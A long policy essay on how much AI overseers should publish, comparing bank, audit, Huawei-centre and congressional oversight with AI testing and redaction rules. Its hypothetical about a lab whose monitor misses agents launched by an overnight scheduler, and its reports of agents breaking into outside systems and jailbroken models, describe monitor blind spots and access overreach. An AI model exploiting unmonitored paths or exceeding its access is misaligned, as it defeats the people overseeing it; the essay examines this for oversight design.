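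The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed rules in June, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) followed in August. Both proposals would let banks share confidential findings with affiliates, service providers and possible merger partners without asking the agencies first, provided the recipients sign confidentiality agreements. The findings would still be protected from public disclosure, according to Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules*.

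The OCC's proposal goes further in two ways that could eventually help outsiders. Trade associations and non-profits could receive anonymised information and publish it in aggregate, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*. Heightened confidentiality could end after 25 years, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). That would help historians, but neither change would give depositors information about their own bank in time to use it. Comments on both proposals closed by 5 October.

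Meanwhile, the agencies said in July that they would limit the sending and storing of highly sensitive examination data and use alternatives such as on-site reviews, according to Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*. They also promised to tell affected banks about a data breach within 72 hours. AI overseers could likewise examine model weights on site, without creating another copy for a foreign government to steal. But FOIA requesters can't obtain evidence left with the company, which weakens public accountability.

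### How far the lessons carry to AI

The United States has more than 4,000 insured banks, so regulators can publish totals without exposing any one of them. Each quarter the FDIC reports how many banks have a score of 4 or 5, the two worst, and their combined assets, but doesn't name them. An AI overseer that covered five developers couldn't conceal a failing lab's identity this way, and if it reported one serious fault, people would try to guess which lab was responsible.

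Totals can also give people false reassurance. At the end of 2022 the FDIC's list had 39 banks with combined assets of about $47 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had more than $200 billion, so anyone could work out that it wasn't on the list. Examiners had criticised it repeatedly but had not rated it badly enough to put it there. A count of faults in AI models would have the same weakness if testers could leave out a fault by calling it minor.

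The small number of labs also limits what researchers can learn, because the comparison Kleymenova and Tomy made of orders across many banks and counties can't be repeated with five companies. Their results suggest which direction publicity would push an AI overseer, but not how far. The New York Fed's experience may apply better to AI labs, because its examiners also dealt with a few powerful firms whose staff they saw every day.

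A bank failure has a date and a cost, so Congress was able to write a rule that triggers a review automatically. AI has no agreed equivalent. Lawmakers could use events such as a model breaking into another organisation's systems, but many harms would be harder to trace to a model. For example, a criminal who used one to plan an attack might never reveal it. Regulators would also need to review near misses, because a review after the worst kind of AI accident would come too late.

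Examiners also know roughly what a healthy bank looks like, and audit inspectors can compare an audit with published standards. AI testers have no agreed pass mark for a safeguard, which makes it harder to decide whether a developer has fixed a fault. Any version of the 12-month rule would depend on that decision.

A bank can't shut out its examiners, and a firm that refuses PCAOB inspection can't go on auditing companies listed in the United States for long. Bank regulators could therefore publish enforcement orders after 1989 without worrying that banks would stop cooperating altogether. Because the banking evidence comes from regulators with compulsory access, it can't show whether publicity would lead a lab to withdraw models it shares voluntarily. UK AISI's short record is better evidence on that.

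Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had powers that CAISI lacks, including the power to order fixes, yet they let serious findings go unresolved. A tester that can only advise is at least as likely to have its warnings ignored. CAISI also issues no orders that a law like the 1989 one could make public. The June export controls on Anthropic's models are the closest equivalent, and a similar law for AI could begin by requiring the Commerce Department to publish its reasons for such restrictions.

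## Redacted public reports

Bank and audit regulators mostly keep whole categories of findings private. Redaction is more selective because the overseer writes up everything it found, removes particular passages and publishes the rest. How much the public learns depends on what the overseer may remove, who decides, who checks the removals, when the removed passages become public and what happens if nobody publishes a report.

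### One finding in four versions

Suppose a government inspector visits a developer, Lab A, whose staff use AI agents to write code and run experiments. A monitoring system is supposed to record everything the agents do, so that staff can spot dangerous behaviour. The inspector compares the monitoring logs with the company's server records and finds that a tenth of the activity is missing. Her full text reads:

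> Between 2 and 6 March, Lab A's servers recorded 20,000 actions by internal agents, but the monitoring logs contained only 18,000. Most of the missing actions came from agents launched through the overnight scheduler, which does not send its commands to the monitor. Staff reported the gap on 14 January, but managers postponed the repair until after a product launch.

The redacted text replaces "the overnight scheduler, which does not send its commands to the monitor" with "one internal tool (name and details removed: security)" and leaves the rest unchanged. The pooled version reads, "Across five developers, monitoring recorded an average of 96% of internal agents' actions." The verdict reads, "Lab A's internal monitoring needs improvement."

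| Version | What an outsider can work out | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | How big the gap is, what caused it, and that managers knew and waited | A way to act inside Lab A without leaving a record |
| Redacted text | How big the gap is, and that managers knew and waited | That one tool escapes the monitor, which is a hint to someone already inside |
| Pooled statistics | How well the industry does on average | Little, unless someone can combine it with other figures |
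| Verdict only | That an inspector looked and had a complaint | Nothing useful to an attacker, though Lab A's reputation suffers |

The full text would help only someone who can already reach Lab A's systems, such as an intruder, a disloyal employee or one of the agents. An agent with web access could read that the scheduler goes unmonitored. Lab A might also unknowingly train its next model on the report. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the possibility that an agent would exploit this information is hard to dismiss.

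The redacted text removes most of that danger and keeps the facts that a critic of Lab A would want. It also keeps the raw numbers, which specialists need to judge how precise "about a tenth" is. If those 20,000 actions are a fair sample of the year's activity, the true share of missing actions is probably between 9.6% and 10.4%. With a sample of 50, the range would be about 2% to 18%. Agents often repeat the same action, so the real ranges would be wider.

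Pooled statistics protect Lab A only while the other labs' figures stay private. Suppose the five labs record 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 90% of their agents' actions, an average of 96%, and Lab A's figure is the lowest. If Lab A left the scheme and the next report gave an average of 97.5% for the remaining four, anyone could calculate its figure, since 5 × 96 − 4 × 97.5 = 90. The other labs could also expose it by publishing their own results, which the lab with 99% has an incentive to do. Customers would then wonder about the labs that stayed silent, and the next best would publish too, until only the worst was left. Economists call this unravelling. It would be good for the public, but it means an overseer of five companies can't honestly promise them that pooling will keep them anonymous.

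The meaning of a verdict depends on the standard behind it. Lab A passes if the overseer requires monitoring to record 85% of activity and fails if the overseer requires 95%. If the pass mark is secret, an overseer that wants to avoid trouble can lower it without anyone noticing.

For this finding, the redacted text is clearly the best of the four. The overseer could print the five-lab average beside it to show readers that Lab A was unusual.

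### Who removes passages, and who checks

Lab A would probably ask for more removals. It might call the 10% figure a trade secret, or argue that the timing of a repair is internal business. If the company makes the final decision, it can remove whatever embarrasses it, but the inspector's agency can use the same power to hide its own mistakes, such as missing the gap on an earlier visit.

One workable compromise is to have the company propose each redaction with a reason, the agency decide, and a neutral official settle disputes. The European Commission does something like this in competition cases, where a hearing officer independent of the officials running the case rules on companies' claims that passages of a decision are confidential.

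The overseer also has to choose how to remove a passage. A black box shows readers where the missing text is and roughly how long it is, so using a vaguer phrase instead is often safer. Blacked-out text can also remain readable. In 2023 the public learned what Sony had spent on two of its PlayStation games because figures crossed out with a marker pen in a court filing were still legible in the scan.

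Readers can't see what was removed, so someone who has read both versions has to tell them whether the cuts change the meaning. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, has provided for regular Risk Reports. In some cases outside reviewers see these reports with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. METR did a trial run in 2025 on Anthropic's pilot report about the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR had access to material missing from the public version, broadly agreed with the conclusion and criticised some of the reasoning.

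Besides saying whether the redactions are reasonable, a reviewer in this position could publish how many passages the company removed and on what grounds, which removals it disagrees with, and whether someone who read only the public version would reach a different conclusion. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI allow some of this, since Apollo may say how redactions affect its conclusions. The members of Parliament who asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's October report had no such statement from a neutral reader.

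This kind of review can't catch anything the company left out of both the full and redacted versions. If Lab A wrote its own risk report and had never compared its logs with its server records, the full text wouldn't mention the gap, and a reviewer could truthfully certify that the redactions hid nothing important. A government inspector who writes the full text herself avoids this problem, provided she had enough access to find the gap.

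### What developers must publish

The most detailed redaction rules now in force cover documents that developers write about themselves. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to describe and justify any redactions in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the original for five years.

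Nobody outside the company has to read the unredacted report, though the state's attorney general could presumably ask for it in a lawsuit. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Lab A would take a legal risk if it published a false claim that it monitors all its internal agents, and a smaller one if it removed the relevant paragraph and cited cybersecurity as the reason.

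Lab A's gap might never become public under SB 53. It concerns models the company uses internally, so it would most naturally go in the confidential summary of internal risks that the Office of Emergency Services receives, normally every three months. Only staff who need the information may read the summary, and the public can't request it.

From 2027 the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised, pooled information, but only about critical safety incidents. The law's definition covers certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A gap in the logs doesn't meet this definition, even though such deception would be easiest to miss there. The attorney general will publish a similar pooled report on warnings from employees, which could include the gap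 if an engineer reported it.

Because there are so few large developers, the office will also have to guard against readers subtracting known figures from a published total to work out a company's confidential ones. The office is not allowed to include anything in its reports that would compromise a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and a cautious official could read that as a reason to publish little more than a total.

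The EU's approach gives the public less text but a regulator more. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office unredacted copies of their safety frameworks and of their reports on individual models. They publish only summarised versions, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report has to include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but may omit commercially sensitive information or anything that would weaken the developer's protections. Signatories can skip the summary if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

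Officials in Brussels could therefore find the gap by comparing Lab A's summary with its full report, if the full report described it. Californian officials ordinarily couldn't make that comparison. But the code doesn't require the AI Office to tell the public what it finds, and a developer that considers publication unnecessary can argue that it has kept its promise without publishing anything.

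### Illinois and the White House accord

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, requires large developers to commission an audit every year from 1 January 2028, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the lead auditor must sign the audit report, which has to cover whether the developer substantially complied with its obligations, any material deviations, its internal controls, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest.

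Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy that it has redacted itself. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public and national security as grounds for redaction.

The law firms' summaries differ on which version of the audit report the state receives. Skadden, Morrison Foerster and McDermott all say the developer sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says only that they receive "the audit report", which could mean the full one. If the other three firms are right, state officials will see no more than anyone who visits the company's website. The auditor will know what is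 missing, but none of these summaries mentions a duty to object to excessive redactions. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model plus five years, so officials could probably get it once they had a reason to investigate.

Whether an Illinois audit would catch Lab A's gap depends partly on what Lab A has promised, because Carahsoft describes the audit as a check on compliance with the developer's own safety framework. If Lab A has promised to record all internal agent activity, the gap is a deviation that the auditor has to report. If it has promised "appropriate monitoring", the auditor has to decide whether 90% is appropriate. A developer that expects to publish the answer has a reason to make vaguer promises.

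The White House accord of September 2026, which six companies signed, also calls for outside audits but does not require anyone to publish them. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the one-page document sets no qualifications for auditors, names no agency to supervise the companies and contains no penalties. The auditors report to an independent committee of each company's board. The accord nonetheless promises that these steps will give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

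The pact's language is also weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies points out that the signatories say they "believe" they "should" adopt the controls. They use "will" only for a commitment to meet regularly and write standards.

A company could therefore announce that it had passed an independent audit and publish nothing else. Readers would learn only the verdict, and only from the company that paid for the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that two developers could fulfil the commitment with audits of very different rigour. One auditor might examine only a narrow part of the company, or might have helped design the controls it was judging. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave the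 auditor's independence undefined.

| Rule | What the public gets | Who outside the company gets the uncut version | What happens if the company publishes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Nobody, unless the state asks for it | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where necessary to manage systemic risk | The AI Office | The AI Office may question whether the company complies with the AI Act |
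| Illinois SB 315 | A summary and a redacted audit report, from 2028 | The auditor, and perhaps state officials | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each further violation |
| White House accord | Nothing required | The auditor | Nothing |

None of these rules requires a government overseer to publish a redacted report on a particular developer. The most relevant experience with such reports comes from telecommunications.

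### Britain's Huawei centre

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an arrangement with the British government. Officials were worried about the company's role in the country's phone networks, and the centre let experts look for weaknesses in Huawei's products. Huawei owned and funded the centre. Its staff, 39 people at the end of 2019, needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

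In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and the government set up the Oversight Board early the next year. By 2020 the board's chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and his deputy was a senior Huawei executive. The other members came from government and phone companies. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether Huawei's evaluation centre could work independently of the company's headquarters, and in 2019 found no major concerns.

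The board reported to the prime minister's National Security Adviser every year, and the government published the reports. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board concluded that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In its report for 2017–18, the board could provide "only limited assurance". In March 2019 it reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) called the report the most detailed public expression of concern about the company's security by any national government to date.

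That report contained facts that other engineers could assess. For instance, the centre's staff had found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in one product. This is a problem because engineers who repair a flaw in one copy may miss the other 69. The detail was of little use to an attacker, since the board did not explain how to exploit any of the copies.

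The board's 2020 report also showed how to disclose a dangerous flaw after the danger has passed. In 2019 the centre's staff had found a vulnerability of "national significance", and British phone companies had to take "extraordinary action" before it caused an outage or an attack, according to Commsrisk, a website on telecoms risk. The report said the board saw no need for a confidential annex, so the published text contained its full analysis. Readers of a redacted AI report would benefit from an equally plain statement of whether anything was left out.

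The 2020 report was also unanimous. Huawei's own executive agreed to its finding that the board had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could fix the underlying defects. A board overseeing AI could copy this arrangement by letting the developer's representative read the draft and record a disagreement, but not block publication.

Public criticism didn't get Huawei to fix its engineering. The board found only limited progress in 2020, and in 2021 it found "no overall improvement" over three years, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*. The government banned Huawei from the country's 5G networks in 2020 after new American sanctions, and the board had no part in that decision. The reports did give operators and members of Parliament a dated public record of faults that the company had promised to fix and hadn't.

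The centre is evidence that an inspector who works inside a company, is paid by it, and has access to its secrets can publish damaging conclusions year after year. It is weaker evidence that an American overseer would do the same to an American lab, because Huawei was a foreign company that many British politicians already distrusted and that the government could exclude from the market. CAISI is in a similar position to the British board only when it tests Chinese models, and it has readily published those results.

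### When an overseer stops publishing

The Huawei reports then stopped, although the centre was still working. In 2023 City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relayed a *Telegraph* report that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, had decided to shelve the next one. Every page of the 2020 report had carried a notice that the information was exempt under the UK's Freedom of Information Act. The government had apparently always regarded publication as its own choice, and a minister could end it without breaking any law.

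A legal duty to publish is harder to drop, but it can also fail. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work, and the law requires the office to post online the annual reports it sends to Congress. By August 2026 it had moved the whole collection, including reports that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department staff card, according to Military Times. An official defended the move by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI tools on the reports to build detailed profiles of the American military's vulnerabilities.

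This concern has some basis. An official who clears a report for release judges the danger of that report alone, but software that reads 20 years of reports may find a pattern that nobody considered. An overseer of AI labs would face the same problem as its redacted reports piled up. One report might mention a gap in overnight monitoring and another a shortage of night staff. The overseer should check each new report against the old ones before releasing it. Withdrawing old reports would mostly inconvenience other readers, since adversaries have had years to copy them.

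The circumstances also gave critics reason for suspicion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts at the office in 2025, and it lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. The department later proposed a $1.5 trillion budget for 2027. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation by 26 August. They argued that public reports help make sure critical deficiencies get fixed before they injure or kill service members.

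The duty failed because nobody could easily enforce it. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington held that under FOIA a judge can order an agency to give records to the person who sued for them, but can't order it to post them for everyone. The appeals court for the western states disagreed two years later. The Department of Agriculture took its animal welfare inspection reports offline in February 2017 and did not fully restore them until Congress ordered it to, almost three years later. The Illinois law puts the duty to publish on the company and lets the attorney general fine it, but no official has equivalent power over a government office that breaks its own duty to publish.

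A law on AI reports could reduce this risk by having someone other than the overseer publish them. The inspector could file the redacted report with an independent body, which would publish it on a set date unless a court ordered otherwise. Congress took a similar step in 2022, when it told agencies to send most of the reports it requires to the Government Publishing Office, which posts them on its website. That office still depends on agencies to hand the reports over. The law could also let any citizen sue to have a report posted, and require the overseer to announce each completed review within a few days, so that people would at least know that a report existed and was late.

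### A deadline for unfixed faults

The American audit board makes its criticisms of a firm public only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. If lawmakers applied this rule to AI unchanged, it would sometimes make the wrong criticisms public. Publishing a fault in an audit firm's training programme doesn't help anyone attack the firm, but publishing an unfixed gap in Lab A's monitoring would help attackers until someone closed it. Once Lab A had closed the gap, publishing it would do almost no harm and would give good evidence that the inspector did her job, but the audit rule would keep it secret.

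Software security researchers have a better-suited practice. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix each one. If the maker does, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. Otherwise it publishes when the 90 days end. In 2025 it also began announcing the company, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without any technical details.

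An AI overseer could combine this timetable with redaction. For Lab A, it might work as follows.

| When | What the overseer publishes |
|---|---|
| One week after telling Lab A | That it has an open serious finding about internal monitoring, and the date of the deadline |
| 30 days after a confirmed repair | The full text, without trade secrets |
| 90 days, if Lab A has not made the repair | The redacted text, with Lab A's reply |
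| When Lab A eventually makes the repair or retires the scheduler | The passages removed earlier |

The overseer publishes the least detail while the fault is open and the most once it is closed. Lab A can't prevent publication by doing nothing.

However, publishing repaired faults weakens a lab's incentive to repair them. Suppose a repair would cost Lab A 8, publication of an unrepaired fault would cost it 15, and publication of a repaired one would cost it 4 (all invented figures). If the overseer publishes only unrepaired faults, as under the audit rule, Lab A saves 7 by making the repair. If the overseer publishes both kinds, Lab A's total cost after a repair is 8 + 4 = 12, so it still makes the repair but saves only 3.

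The margin matters because overseers grant extensions. If Lab A thinks the overseer will publish at the deadline with probability *q*, its expected loss from waiting is 15*q*. Under the audit rule, it makes the repair if *q* is above 8 ÷ 15, or about 53%. If the overseer also publishes fixed faults, *q* has to be above 12 ÷ 15, or 80%. An overseer that publishes everything therefore has to be much stricter about its deadlines. The audit board's record is not encouraging, since it took more than three years to publish its criticisms of Deloitte.

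A deadline might deter fewer labs than immediate publication would, because a lab that repairs its faults quickly avoids the worst headlines. Where access is voluntary, the labs most likely to withdraw are those with faults they can't or won't repair, which are also the labs that most need inspection. A legal duty to accept inspection would prevent them from withdrawing. Even without such a duty, UK AISI has published faults in named companies' models within weeks and kept its access to OpenAI. It has not yet had to publish a finding that a company refused to act on.

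Someone also has to decide whether a fault is fixed. For Lab A this is easy, because the inspector can compare the logs with the server records again and check whether the missing tenth has shrunk to, say, less than 1%. No comparable test can show that a safeguard is fixed, because testers may still get past it with a new phrasing. The overseer could measure how long a skilled tester takes to get past the repaired safeguard and publish that time at the deadline, which would inform customers without revealing the method.

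## Briefings for legislators and other cleared reviewers

Readers of a redacted report have to trust whoever removed the passages. Another compromise is to publish little or nothing but let a few people outside the overseer, either elected legislators or auditors who report to them, read everything.

Supporters can argue that most people would rather have someone independent of both the agency and the company check that serious faults get fixed, and push for action if they don't, than read test logs themselves. In the earlier example, a government tester's superiors failed to pursue her warning about a new model. If a legislative committee has a right to the file, its staff can ask who dropped the matter and why. The committee can then call that official to testify, cut the agency's budget or change the law. It also includes members of rival parties, at least one of which usually gains from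 exposing an administration's mistakes, and voters can remove members who ignore those mistakes.

Confidential briefings avoid most of the harms of publication, because rivals, customers and attackers learn nothing unless someone leaks the findings. In the earlier model of a lab's decision to take part, a briefing raises the chance of publication only by the chance of a leak. Briefings can also pass Thompson's test for legitimate secrets, since citizens can debate who should see the findings without seeing the findings themselves.

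American law puts few obstacles in the way of briefing Congress. FOIA's exemptions give agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, although the Justice Department applies this to committees and not to members acting alone. Members can see classified information by virtue of their office, but their staff need security clearances.

### How legislators and auditors oversee other secret work

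The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigations found that American agencies had spied on citizens and plotted to kill foreign leaders. The National Security Act requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant failures. The committees have their own cleared staff and do most of their work in closed session.

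For covert action, a president who cites extraordinary circumstances can initially inform only eight people, known as the Gang of Eight. They are the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The Bush administration used similarly narrow briefings for its warrantless surveillance programme. After a July 2003 briefing, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney, "I am neither a technician nor an attorney." He added that, without being able to consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, much less endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it only after the *New York Times* exposed the programme in December 2005. A legislator who hears a verbal summary of a model evaluation without an adviser in the room would face much the same difficulty.

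Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them, Parliament appoints them, and they elect their own chair. The committee's criticism led to the Huawei Oversight Board. It sees secret material from the intelligence agencies and publishes reports in which asterisks mark the removed passages. The prime minister decides what to remove, after consulting the committee, and can delay a report by taking a long time to review it. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019. He did not clear it until after the general election that December, and it was published only in July 2020, when a new committee finally met.

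The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has a legal right to federal agencies' records, can sue to get them, and must keep them as confidential as the agency did. A 1978 law lets it audit the bank regulators, including their confidential examination files, as long as it doesn't publicly identify an open bank.

A 2018 GAO report on the cybersecurity of American weapons may be the best existing template for reporting AI findings. The auditors read the Pentagon's secret test results and reported that one two-person team took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. GAO didn't name the system in the public report and offered Congress a classified briefing with the details.

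Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine and report to Congress twice a year. They are easier to remove than the head of GAO, who serves a single 15-year term. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

| Reviewer | What it can see | Who decides what the public reads |
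|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Intelligence activities, with narrower notice of some covert action | Usually the executive, though either chamber can vote to release material |
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | Secret material from the intelligence agencies, unless a minister vetoes disclosure | The prime minister, after consulting the committee |
| Government Accountability Office | Most agency records, though the president can block access to some intelligence files | GAO, except for classified or legally protected passages |
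| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records | The inspector general, with the same exceptions |

No single congressional committee oversees the whole pre-release review of AI models. The science and commerce committees oversee CAISI because it belongs to the Commerce Department, while the intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA. Other committees are responsible for the Treasury and CISA.

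### What members of Congress heard and asked in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on frontier models in separate classified sessions in April, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). Committee members also watched a demonstration of jailbroken models, meaning models whose safeguards someone has bypassed. Representative August Pfluger afterward called it "very scary". Such sessions can teach legislators what models can do, but they don't show whether the government's testers are competent, and when a company gives the briefing, it chooses what to present.

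On 11 June, Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, publicly repeated a claim he had heard in private. He told a banking hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, and no agency had publicly confirmed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified weaknesses in sensitive systems during a testing exercise, according to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026). This account is milder, because identifying weaknesses doesn't mean that anyone exploited them. The two accounts may describe the same test. The public heard an alarming claim but had no way to learn what access the model had started with or how many systems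 the testers had tried.

The administration received three letters that summer asking directly about its secrecy, and only Senator Budd's came from a Republican. He wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, and his office made the letter public four days later. He asked for publication, not a briefing, and set no deadline. He also pointed out that the June order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

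On 3 August, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent six officials nine questions about how the government decides to restrict a model (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked what standards and legal powers officials use, which agencies decide, and how a company can appeal. They also asked how officials record the changes they request from a developer, formally or informally, to comply with FOIA and the Federal Records Act. If officials request a change by phone and nobody writes it down, a committee will have no record of it to review.

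The three developers that had commented on the draft framework knew more about the rules than the senators who were asking about them.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August, asking him to justify the removal of two CAISI directors, the deletion of documents about testing agreements, and the block on publishing model assessments (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for answers by 1 September. His main concern, however, was that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

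Legislators did not ask in any of the three letters to see what CAISI had found in an American model. Full answers would have told them the rules and the reasons for secrecy, but not whether testers had found serious faults or whether developers had fixed them.

No reply to any of the letters is publicly known, though the senators may have received a classified one. The Commerce Department's record with Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, is discouraging. In October she wrote that the department hadn't formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, or produced a single document, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). It's unclear from the announcement whether any of those requests concerned CAISI.

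A letter from an individual member of Congress has little legal force. In 2017 the Justice Department advised that members, including a committee's senior minority-party member, have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or committee delegates it to them. Agencies may choose to answer their questions but don't have to.

That obstacle should shrink in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, and promised investigations. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, or ask their committees to. But an administration can fight subpoenas in court for years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019 and didn't hear from him until June 2021. GAO may be quicker, since it also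 accepts requests from senior minority members and has its own right to records.

### What the bills would require

The best-known bill on government testing is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to submit any system that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train to a classified testing programme in the Department of Energy, and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused couldn't release the system and would pay at least $1 million a day.

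Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Hawley as saying the bill would keep "Congress and the American people" better informed about risks, but its reporting requirements are narrower than that. It requires a formal report to the company on the test results, and a plan to Congress for permanent federal oversight within 360 days, updated yearly, that summarises test outcomes and identifies key trends. It doesn't require any public report, or require the department to tell Congress about a particular model. If a tester's superiors dropped a serious finding, Congress might see it a year later as part of a trend, or not at all. Another clause could fix this by requiring a list of every model that a company released with a serious finding unresolved.

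The two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, after reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Ten House members from both parties also wrote to House leaders that Congress couldn't rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess.

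Two other proposals would give the government or outside reviewers more access:

- The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the NSA examine powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* mentions no duty to report the results to Congress or the public.
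- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would make developers publish information about their models, report safety incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. It concentrates on the companies, so it would do less to show how well the government's own testers work.

If the NSA does most of the testing, the intelligence committees are the natural reviewers, because they already have cleared staff and secure rooms. In August, the agency's deputy director wouldn't say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA must report its intelligence activities to those committees, but it isn't clear that testing a company's product counts as one. Congress could settle the question with one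 sentence in a bill.

Some House Democrats prefer a select committee on AI, which could follow a test across every agency involved. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, hadn't ruled one out by October, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In November more than two dozen House members formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to assess incidents through members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. A caucus has no legal right to records, so it will depend on what those contacts choose to share.

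### Whether a secret reviewer can hold a secret overseer to account

Sagar extended his argument about state secrecy in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), where he objects that secret oversight by Congress only moves the problem from the agency to the committee overseeing it, because citizens can't tell whether the committee is doing its job either. The committee also relies on the agency to disclose its mistakes, and members may protect a president of their own party or attack one from the other.

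A rough calculation with invented figures shows how far this objection holds. Suppose, as before, that there is a 30% chance that the overseer is captured. Suppose also that a committee that carefully reviews the overseer's files says publicly that it is satisfied with 90% of effective overseers and 20% of captured ones, while a committee that doesn't review them always says it is satisfied.

| What the committee tells the public | Chance of capture if the committee is certainly diligent | Chance of capture if the committee is as likely to be idle as diligent |
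|---|---|---|
| It is satisfied | 9% | 21% |
| It is not satisfied | 77% | 77% |

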